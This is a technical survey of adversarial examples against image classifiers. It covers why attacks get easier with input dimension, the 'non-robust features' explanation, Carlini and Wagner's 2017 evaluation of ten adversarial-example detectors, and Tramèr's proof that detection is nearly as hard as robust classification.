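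The experiment therefore supports an effect of dimension, but not the theorems that first predicted one, because their main assumption became less accurate while the attacks became easier. It also doesn't show that robust classifiers exist. Pal and colleagues' localisation condition is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, and nobody has a practical way to measure whether classes of photographs are also far enough apart.

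The cause may lie in the networks. Engineers usually give a unit with n inputs random initial weights of about 1/√n, which keeps its total in a steady range. An attack that changes each input by ε, following the signs of the weights, then shifts the total by about ε√n, so the change needed per input falls as 1/√n, whatever the data look like. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved this for many kinds of network before training in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. In their experiments the effect persisted after training, but strong penalties on large gradients weakened it.

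This account predicts a 6.25-fold fall between 64 and 400 pixels. In the undefended networks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the fall ranged from 2.6-fold to 11.5-fold on the food and AI-generated pictures. The prediction has the right order of magnitude, but the networks differ too much for this account to be the whole explanation.

Localised data may even contribute to the problem. A network is trained only on pictures from a thin part of the space, so little constrains its behaviour elsewhere. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied networks with two layers of weights, trained on data in idealised clusters. They proved that a wider gap between the number of inputs and the number of dimensions in which the data vary reduces the change needed to cause an error. A larger version of the same photograph widens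 this gap because it adds many inputs but little new information.

### The inputs that a network confidently accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network places in that class with a probability above 90%. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, which was 94.78% accurate on ordinary pictures and 0% accurate under attack, they estimated that this set has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. They estimated that the photographs of a single class have about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the method. Haldar and colleagues obtained similar estimates, between 9 and 32, for the CIFAR-10 photographs as a whole.

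Salvatore and colleagues sampled the set by starting with random static, in which each number is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. They adjusted the picture by gradient ascent until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this up to a million times and estimated the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways.

The participation ratio is based on how much the samples vary in each of the main directions. If these variances are v₁, v₂ and so on, it equals

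$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is exactly k. The ratio is lower when a few directions dominate. This method gave 3,060 for the network and 10 for photographs.

The other method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^{1/d}, which is 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.0002 for 3,060. This method estimated about 20 dimensions for photographs and at least 500 for the network. The estimate for the network is only a lower bound because the number of samples needed for accuracy grows exponentially with d.

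Salvatore and colleagues linked dimension to vulnerability with a simple model, in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance to it from a random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the cube differ by a mean square of 1/6 in each dimension, or 512 in total when D is 3,072. Every dimension that the ellipsoid lacks contributes its full 1/6. In the dimensions that it has, only the part of the distance beyond its radius counts. With radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them.

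The formula also shows that high dimension alone doesn't bring the set close. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but an R of 1 is still at a squared distance of about 468. Even a squared distance of 50 means a change of length 7, four times the longest change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. The model therefore explains how a larger set can be closer to every picture, but not why real adversarial examples are so close.

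The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks, one standard and 17 trained to resist attacks. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower estimated dimension. For the most robust networks, the average participation ratio fell to about 250 and the neighbour-based estimate to about 150. The squared distance from static to the set rose from nearly zero to about 600.

Samples from the standard network looked like static to a person. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples for the deer, dog and horse classes were recognisable animals, and these classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trends on ImageNet, where a standard network's set had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528.

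### What the dimension estimate measures

In the strict mathematical sense, the set has 3,072 dimensions for every one of these networks, robust or not. A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so if it is more than 90% confident about a picture, it remains so after any small enough change in any direction. The estimates therefore measure how widely the samples spread, which depends partly on how the researchers found those samples.

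The starting point matters most for the standard network. A million pictures of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The standard network classifies static as a cat after a very small adjustment, so the samples are still almost pure static and we would expect a participation ratio of about 3,060. This result is strong evidence that regions for every class lie close to almost any static picture. It is weaker evidence about the shape or volume of those regions, because the search stops at the first acceptable picture.

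The method itself also partly creates the link between dimension and distance. The further the search moves from static, the less the result resembles static, so larger distances tend to come with lower estimated dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for trucks, starting from photographs of other classes, and the distances were slightly shorter but closely followed those from static. This supports their finding about distance but doesn't remove the bias in the estimate of dimension. They also had to modify the search for some robust networks, and it failed for two combinations of network and class.

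The comparison with photographs is uneven too, because the network's set includes every image it accepts, while the figure of 10 or 20 dimensions describes only actual photographs. People would also recognise a cat under faint static, and such images vary in all 3,072 dimensions, though only slightly in most of them.

A correlation across 18 networks does not show that a lower dimension causes robustness. Training against attacks could produce both, by forcing the network to ignore changes that don't alter the visible content. A better test would be to reduce the dimension directly, without training on attacked pictures, and then measure robustness. For designing a detector, the more useful finding is that standard networks can be highly confident about static, so high confidence is no sign that an input is normal.

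### Perturbations that carry real evidence

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a rival explanation, that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that really predict the class. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it classify pictures, including patterns that people cannot see.

They define a feature as any function f that computes a number from a picture. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change to each picture. A feature that is useful but not robust is called non-robust.

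Such features are easy to imagine in high dimensions. Suppose that each of a picture's 150,528 numbers is on average 0.01, or 2.55 brightness levels, higher in one class than in the other, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single number is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the average of all the numbers typically lies nearly eight of its own standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes, so it is enough to classify pictures almost perfectly. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.01 towards the other class moves this average to a value typical of that class. Real pixels are not independent, but a faint pattern spread over many of them can have the same effect.

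To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training picture, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each picture with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

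When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every image the label of the next class, so every dog was labelled a frog. A network that learned the visible content would then call every dog in the test a frog and get everything wrong, but the new network was 43.7% accurate. It could have learned the correct association only from the perturbations. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with the random labels and 64.4% in the harder version.

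A control supports this reading. When an adversarially trained network guided the perturbations instead, accuracy in the harder version fell to 5.8%. The new network had mostly learned the visible content, since its predictions matched the shifted labels on 65.5% of the test pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main experiment and reported accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones.

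Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a training set from the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set gave a robust accuracy of 21.85% against changes of length 0.5, compared with 0% for the original pictures. This result is more fragile, since the same approach gave only 2.0% when Crawford and colleagues repeated it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, so removing these from a dataset is harder than the original experiment suggested.

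The account also explains why perturbations often transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same useful patterns. Salvatore and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why the accepted regions of robust networks are so much less spread out. But a network that ignores faint patterns would also need larger, more visible changes before it accepted static as a cat, so the objection isn't decisive. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some adversarial examples have other causes.

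### What real evidence means for a detector

If a perturbation adds to a picture of a dog a pattern that also occurs in ordinary frog pictures, a detector can't find the attack by looking for patterns that never occur in unaltered pictures. The network uses the same pattern to recognise real frogs, so a filter that removed it would also remove information that helps the network with unaltered pictures.

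Crawford and colleagues show that what a network learns from adversarial images depends heavily on the kind of attack. They made ordinary adversarial images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, then a second kind that changed one network's answer while other networks of the same design kept the original label. A new network trained on the second kind learned almost nothing, reaching 11.3% accuracy when the labels were random, which shows that these perturbations exploit quirks of a single network.

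They then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured both kinds of picture, as they had with the training pictures. The network returned to the original label for 85.7% of the special pictures but kept the attacker's label for 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial pictures. A detector that looks for unstable labels would therefore catch most attacks that use quirks and miss nearly all those that use real patterns.

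The attacker's budget affects which kind occurs. Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful attack on a standard CIFAR-10 network moved the predictions of four similar networks. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of the successful attacks moved the other networks' predictions by less than a tenth of the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes, compared with 0.2% at the usual budget of 8/255.

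The one remaining clue is that the picture's visible content still belongs to the original class. A detector could check whether that content conflicts with the network's answer, but it would need to recognise the content by a method that the attacker could not also mislead.

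## Ten detectors of 2017 and how they were evaded

A detector only has to notice an attack, not classify the attacked picture correctly. The system can then reject the picture or ask a person to look at it. By early 2017 most attempts to build networks that resist attacks had failed, and several groups turned to detection as the easier task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection and found that all ten could be evaded.

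### Traces that seemed essential to every attack

All ten schemes assume that attacked pictures differ measurably from ordinary ones. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that this must be true by definition. A network performs well on pictures that follow the same distribution as its training data, so pictures it consistently gets wrong must follow a different one. Even if this is right, the difference may be too subtle to detect with any realistic number of pictures. It could also be only the mismatch between what a picture shows and the label the network gives it.

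Three of the schemes train a network to recognise attacks. Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra class for attacked pictures. *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (Gong, Wang and Ku, 2017) trained a separate network to sort pictures into attacked and clean, and reported accuracy above 99%. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) attached a small network to the classifier's inner layers. Attack programs all follow the classifier's gradients, so their changes may share a pattern that a network can learn even though people can't see it.

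Another three rely on principal component analysis, which ranks directions in the input space by how much ordinary pictures vary along them. The leading directions describe broad shapes, and the last ones describe faint detail that hardly varies between pictures. An attack program computes its changes without using this ranking, so they should stand out in the last directions. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that for every handwritten digit they attacked with a single gradient step, activity in those directions was more than ten billion standard deviations above the average for clean digits. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied the same analysis to the network's inner layers. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017)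 describes what is, strictly speaking, a hardened classifier rather than a detector. It uses only the leading directions, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the picture along the others.

Two schemes use other statistical tests. Grosse and colleagues used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy to compare batches of pictures with the training data, and found that 50 attacked digits were usually enough to reveal a difference. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, tested single pictures. They assumed that natural pictures lie on a thin surface in the input space, and that a change with no visible meaning must push a picture off it. Their detector uses activity in the network's last hidden layer to estimate how densely training pictures of the predicted class surround the tested picture.

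The last two schemes alter the network or the picture. Feinman and colleagues also ran the network many times with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units, and measured how much the answers varied. They expected more variation for attacked pictures, which tend to lie in regions where the network has little basis for its answer. Li and Li blurred each picture by averaging over three-by-three blocks of pixels, since a finely tuned change should largely cancel out. After blurring, the correct label was among the network's top five answers for 73.0% of attacked ImageNet pictures, up from almost zero, compared with 86.5% for the original pictures.

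Several of these papers already contained evidence that the traces came from particular attacks. The detector of Gong and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10 pictures in which each number had changed by 0.03, caught 99.97% of such attacks but only 0.3% of those with changes of 0.01. When Grosse and colleagues trained their extra class only on single-step attacks, 90% of attacks that made large changes to a few pixels got through. In the dropout test on CIFAR-10, the variation rose for 83.4% of pictures if the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, but for only 4.0% if it continued well past that point. Li and Li built a detector from the last components that was more than 99% accurate. They abandoned it because those components hardly affect the classification, so an informed attacker could remove the trace while barely weakening the attack.

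### What the attacker knows about the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know the detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector completely, including its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker must therefore develop attacks against a similar detector and rely on them transferring to the real one.

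Any useful detector should stop the zero-knowledge attacker. Many of the original papers tested little beyond this attacker, and they used weak attacks such as a single step along the signs of the gradient. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong label.

With perfect knowledge, the attacker adds the detector's own score to the quantity that the search minimises:

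$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\bigl(\ell_{\text{label}}(x')+\ell_{\text{detector}}(x')\bigr).$$

The first term keeps the altered picture x′ close to the original x. The second is large until the classifier returns the chosen label, and the third is large until the detector accepts the picture. The constant c sets the weight of these two terms relative to the first. Metzen and colleagues had already attacked their own detector with a similar combined objective. At some settings, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 30% while the detector did little better than guessing.

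Evading a detector as well as the classifier can require only a slightly larger change to the input. Suppose the classifier and the detector both have flat boundaries, and the shortest steps across them have lengths a and b. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so one step that crosses both boundaries has a length of about √(a² + b²). If b is half of a, the detector makes the step only 12% longer. Real boundaries curve, and the two directions may be related, so the actual increase has to be measured in experiments.

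### One detector from success to failure

The extra-class detector did very well against attackers who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it for the MNIST digits and trained it on images from their stronger attack. It then detected 98.5% of new attacks on the original classifier and labelled half of the remaining 1.5% correctly, so fewer than 1% succeeded.

They then ran the same attack directly on the network with the extra class, and it succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 length of the change rose from 2.05 for the unprotected network to 2.26, or from about 19 to 21 brightness levels per pixel. The detector had learned to recognise attacks on the old network, but the new network had weak points of its own, and it didn't assign pictures that exploited them to the extra class.

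Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one protected network on each half, and attacked one of them using only the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3, compared with 98% and 5.1 for unprotected networks under the same conditions.

On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even against attackers who didn't know about it. To catch 70% of attacks, it also had to reject 40% of ordinary pictures. If a system received a million pictures and 1,000 of them were attacks, the detector would catch 700 of them and raise about 400,000 false alarms.

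### The results for all ten schemes

The table gives Carlini and Wagner's main results. Each length is the average ℓ2 length of the adversarial change, which is 2.05 for the unprotected MNIST network.

| What the scheme uses | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker fully informed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacks | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; 70% on CIFAR-10 with 40% false alarms | Always evaded; length 2.26 on MNIST |
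| Separate network that sees the picture | Caught 98% on MNIST | Always evaded; length 2.31 on MNIST |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false alarms | Evaded; length rose from 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
| Last principal components of the picture | Worked on MNIST; found no difference on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by changing only the leading components |
| Classifier limited to leading components | Not reported | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
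| Principal components of inner layers | Rejected 92% of clean MNIST pictures and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures | Not reported |
| Statistical test on batches | Missed batches of 100 attacked digits and 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures | Not reported |
| Density of similar training pictures | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded; length 3.81 on MNIST |
| Variation under dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time; length 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
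| Blurring | Undid 80% of attacks that only just changed the label | Evaded with no increase in length |

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them. Against attackers who knew about the detectors, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two gave a substantial amount, but only on simple images.

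Blurring failed completely because averaging over blocks of pixels is equivalent to adding one more layer to the network. The attacker can compute gradients through that layer and attack the combined network like any other.

The evidence against some detectors is weaker than it appears from the overall tally. Li and Li designed their inner-layer detector for ImageNet, where it was about 91% accurate with one network, but Carlini and Wagner tested it only on the two smaller collections. Metzen and colleagues also trained a version of their detector against the combined attack, and it still correctly identified more than 70% of pictures as clean or adversarial, but Carlini and Wagner describe attacking only a version trained on a fixed set of attacks.

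### Why handwritten digits misled

The very large deviations that Hendrycks and Gimpel found arose because each digit sits in the middle of its picture, so pixels near the border are almost always exactly black. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist mainly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training data. The detector divides each component by its usual variation, so even a tiny change at the border produces a very large score. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged. Photographs have no such border, and on CIFAR-10 the difference between attacked and clean pictures disappeared under the stronger attack.

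Digits also need much larger changes to fool a network. The average change of 2.05 on MNIST is twelve times as large as the 0.169 that was enough for an unprotected CIFAR-10 network. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, this is about 19 brightness levels for a digit and less than one for a photograph. A larger change is probably easier to detect, so a detector's success on MNIST is weak evidence that it will work on pictures with more dimensions and more varied content.

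The density test shows the same contrast. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked pictures got a higher density score than the originals, so they looked more typical of the wrong class than the originals had of the correct one. This makes sense because the test relies on the network's last hidden layer, and the attack changes the picture until the last layers respond as they do to the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues had seen the start of this effect on MNIST digits, where the density for the wrong class rose as the attack went on. To evade the test on MNIST, however, informed attackers had to make changes of length 3.81, which people could begin to notice.

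### The detector that did best

The dropout test gave the most protection on photographs, making the changes needed to attack CIFAR-10 images about five times as large. It was the only scheme that Carlini and Wagner didn't consider completely broken. On MNIST the density test required a slightly larger change, although they describe the dropout figure as the largest in their study. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), a later paper on attacks on brain recordings, describes the two tests as the most robust of the ten, but the density test ranks that high only on digits.

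The dropout test still caught 60% of the pictures from Carlini and Wagner's first combined attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the attack's objective. The measure of variation is computed from the network's probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c balanced it against the other terms. They then dropped the detector's score and searched for a picture that many randomly thinned copies of the network would all misclassify in the same way, which would leave no variation to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

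The protection came from having to fool many networks at once. Carlini and Wagner estimate that a CIFAR-10 attack that transfers to another network needs a change about four times as long as one aimed at a single known network, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work. But even the longer change alters each number in the image by only about five brightness levels on average, and people couldn't see it.

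### What the study refuted

Carlini and Wagner refuted the idea that all attacks must leave the traces found in known attacks. For most of the proposed traces, they produced attacked pictures that lacked the trace. Grosse and colleagues had treated a statistical difference as part of the definition of an adversarial example. In the published version of their paper, they added a footnote conceding that attacks based on optimisation evade their approach but need more computation.

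The study covers ten designs and concludes that nobody had yet found a property that separates all attacked pictures from ordinary ones. It doesn't show that every possible detector must fail. A later proof established a more general limit, that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. Researchers have continued to publish new detectors, including some that inspect inputs while a model is running.

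A detector that can be evaded can still be useful if evading it requires changes that people notice. The density test came close to this on MNIST. None of the ten detectors did so on CIFAR-10, where the attacked images still looked the same as the originals.

### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner proposed five rules for future work. The first is to test against the strongest known attacks, because most detectors that catch single-step attacks fail against stronger ones. The inner-layer detector, for example, caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of stronger ones and rejected 28% of clean pictures.

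Designers should also show that their detector withstands an informed attacker, by running a strong search on a smooth objective that covers both the classifier and the detector. Two of the original teams had tried to evade their own detectors and concluded that it was difficult. Gong and colleagues attacked theirs with the gradient-sign method and couldn't disguise any set of attacked pictures, but Carlini and Wagner later evaded it every time. Hendrycks and Gimpel searched for attacked digits with normal activity in the last principal components and found none. A designer's failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is secure, as Tramèr and colleagues found again in 2020.

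The third rule is to report how many attacks a detector catches together with how many clean inputs it rejects, preferably including the share of attacks caught when it rejects 1% of clean inputs. Accuracy alone can hide large differences in both. On a test set that is half attacks, a detector with 60% accuracy might catch a fifth of the attacks and reject no clean inputs, or catch every attack and reject 80% of the clean inputs. False alarms remain a problem for detectors that use a second network. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes one that was trained on clean and attacked simulations of physics events and accepted only about 80% of clean events at strict settings.

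The last two rules are to test on more than MNIST and to publish the code. Code for seven of the ten detectors was unavailable, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them from the published descriptions. Some of the rebuilt detectors may therefore have performed worse than the originals.

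## The proof that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Carlini and Wagner defeated the detectors of 2017 with attacks fitted to each design. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved a result that covers every detector that judges one input at a time. From a detector that withstands all changes up to a distance ε, one can build a classifier that withstands all changes up to ε/2 and makes no more errors. This classifier would take far too long to run, so the theorem doesn't rule out good detectors. But it lets researchers compare claims about detection with what they know about robust classification, which they have studied more thoroughly.

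### The theorem and its proof

Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier with one extra answer, "reject". The detector succeeds on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered picture within ε of x, either gives that same label or rejects. Rejecting an unaltered picture counts as an error, since otherwise a detector that rejected everything would succeed on every picture. The detector's robust accuracy with detection is the share of pictures on which it succeeds.

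The new classifier first runs the detector on its input z. If the detector accepts z, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input. If no such input exists, it guesses.

Suppose the detector succeeds on x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to z. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct, because z lies within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different accepted input w, but the triangle inequality limits how far w can be from x:

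$$d(x,w)\le d(x,z)+d(z,w)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

The detector correctly labels everything it accepts within ε of x, including w, so the classifier correctly labels every z within ε/2 of x. The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is also at least as high as the detector's, because it copies every label the detector gives, and the detector's rejections of unaltered pictures already counted as errors.

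The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111, but can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is nearer. With five copies, the receiver can detect up to four flipped bits and correct up to two.

Unaltered pictures correspond to the valid messages. If the detector succeeds at distance ε on two pictures of different classes, they must be more than ε apart. Otherwise each would count as an altered version of the other, and the detector could not label both correctly. The regions within ε/2 of the two pictures therefore don't overlap, so a classifier can give each region its own label.

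Any limit that holds for all classifiers at distance ε, however long they run, therefore holds for all detectors at distance 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives ε/2, but the theorem implies 2ε.) For example, Shafahi and colleagues showed that when two classes each fill half of the cube, any classifier fails on at least 98.6% of the pictures in one class at an ℓ2 distance of 1. By Tramèr's theorem, any detector fails on at least the same share at distance 2, so the option to reject pictures at most doubles the distance at which the limit applies.

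### From a robust classifier back to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on its input z and searches everything within ε/2 of z for an input that the classifier labels differently. It rejects z if it finds one and otherwise returns the classifier's label for z.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label to everything within ε/2 of x. The detector then accepts the unaltered x, because every point that close to it has the same label. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to z and the detector accepts z, then everything within ε/2 of z has the same label as z. The point halfway between x and z lies within ε/2 of both, so it has both the correct label and the label of z, which must therefore be the same. This step requires a halfway point, which exists for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms but not for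 every measure of distance.

The converse construction, which builds a detector from a robust classifier, lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures because the detector also rejects those within ε/2 of a boundary. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the networks in *RobustBench*, lists the most robust CIFAR-10 network as 93.6% accurate on unaltered pictures and 75.28% accurate under attack at 8/255. A detector built from this network to withstand attacks at 16/255 would answer correctly on at most 75.28% of unaltered pictures. It would reject about 18% of all unaltered pictures even though the network classifies them correctly.

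A certified classifier can serve as a practical version of this detector by rejecting any input whose label it cannot certify at radius ε/2. Fast verifiers sometimes fail to certify safe inputs, so this version rejects more unaltered images than an exhaustive search would.

### A claim of 90%, then and now

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. The first is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known figure without extra training images was about 79%, so experts would have doubted the claim immediately. The second is a detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. The theorem shows that this claim implies the first if computing time is ignored, even though it sounds more believable because detection seems easier.

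The gap has since narrowed. The highest direct measurement at 4/255 appears to be 84.90%, reported in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) for a network that scores 93.26% on unaltered pictures and 70.69% at 8/255. Researchers usually report results for newer networks only at 8/255. The current record there is 75.28%, from *MeanSparse* (2024), which describes a way to block small variations inside a trained network. Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% at 8/255 and 95.76% on unaltered pictures in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

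The accuracy of these networks at 4/255 must lie between their two known figures. For the network with 84.90%, 37% of the total accuracy loss occurred in the first half of the range. If the newer networks follow the same pattern, they would score about 87% and 88% at 4/255. A classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255 would still set a record, but by two or three points rather than eleven. A claim of 90% detection at 8/255 calls for careful testing but would no longer imply a huge breakthrough.

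### The audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors and compared each one's results at ε with those of the best robust classifier at ε/2. For 12 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than any then known.

Most of the original papers didn't report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr calculated a lower limit for it. The detector can reject an unaltered picture or miss an attack, and the classifier can get an unaltered picture wrong. Subtracting the rates of these three errors from 100% gives a lower limit because a picture with more than one error is subtracted more than once. In one CIFAR-10 defence, the detector rejected 20% of unaltered pictures and missed 19% of attacks, and the classifier got 5% of unaltered pictures wrong, so the lower limit is 56%.

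The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with the best classifier known to Tramèr in the last column.

| Year of detector | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection at ε, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| 2018 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| 2019 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| 2019 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| 2019 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| 2019 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
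| 2020 | ℓ2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| 2021 | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |

The detector from 2021 also had a result on handwritten digits that cannot hold for all attacks. It reached at least 74% at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9, but the nearest digit of a different class is on average much closer than that, so an attacker with this budget can replace a typical digit with one from a different class.

The audit treats every result as a claim about all possible attacks. Most of the original papers tested only fixed attacks, so their measurements may be accurate for those. But the theorem makes it implausible that the detectors would also stop an attacker who adapts to them.

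Three of the 12 detectors were among the designs that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017. The theorem would have given reason to doubt them without any new attack, but the gap between a detector's figure and the best classifier's doesn't show how badly the detector fails. The figure for the density and dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues was only seven points above the best classifier's, yet informed attackers evaded it almost every time. A detector's claim can also be false when its figure is below the classifier's.

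Whether a detector's claimed results look plausible also depends on which robust classifiers exist when the claim is judged. One detector's ImageNet results implied a classifier with 68% robust accuracy at 1/255, when Tramèr's comparison network had 55%. *MeanSparse* reports an ImageNet network with 78.86% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 62.12% at 4/255, so its accuracy at 1/255 is probably above 68%. The same detector's CIFAR-10 results still look implausible, because they imply 96% robust accuracy at 2/255, while the network with 84.90% at 4/255 reaches only 89.72% at 2/255.

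### The match between certified detectors and classifiers

Certified defences allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks. Tramèr compared a certified detector from 2021 with a certified classifier from 2020, both for CIFAR-10. The detector had a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the classifier had 39% at 4/255. At twice these distances, the detector had 32% and the classifier had 33%. Detection was therefore about as hard as classification at half the distance, which is consistent with the theorem.

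This evidence is limited because it rests on only two pairs of figures. Tramèr also points out that the theorem means less for certified defences, where unlimited computing time clearly helps. With enough time, anyone could certify a robust network by checking every possible input within the radius. The match also didn't last. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reported a classifier with a certified accuracy of 41.78% at 8/255, higher than the detector's 37% at the same distance, even though the classifier never rejects an input.

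### Whether computing time could make the difference

The theorem leaves open whether fast detectors are easier to build than fast classifiers, because the classifier it constructs relies on a slow search. With a search radius of 4/255, each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 numbers can take up to nine values, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to check. A gradient search would be much quicker but could miss pictures that the detector accepts. Tramèr considers it implausible that this search-based approach could ever give an efficient classifier.

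Results about computing time therefore don't carry over from classifiers to detectors. For some artificial problems, researchers have proved under cryptographic assumptions that a robust classifier exists but no efficient method can learn it. A robust detector for such a problem could still be easy to learn.

Tramèr's case against the published detectors also assumes that a very robust classifier would be a breakthrough even if it were extremely slow. The main argument for this assumption is that robustness seems to be limited by the amount of training data, not by computation. The construction needs no additional data because it uses the trained detector unchanged. For one artificial problem, in which each class follows a normal distribution, robust classification provably needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10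 can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is extending this robustness to new images.

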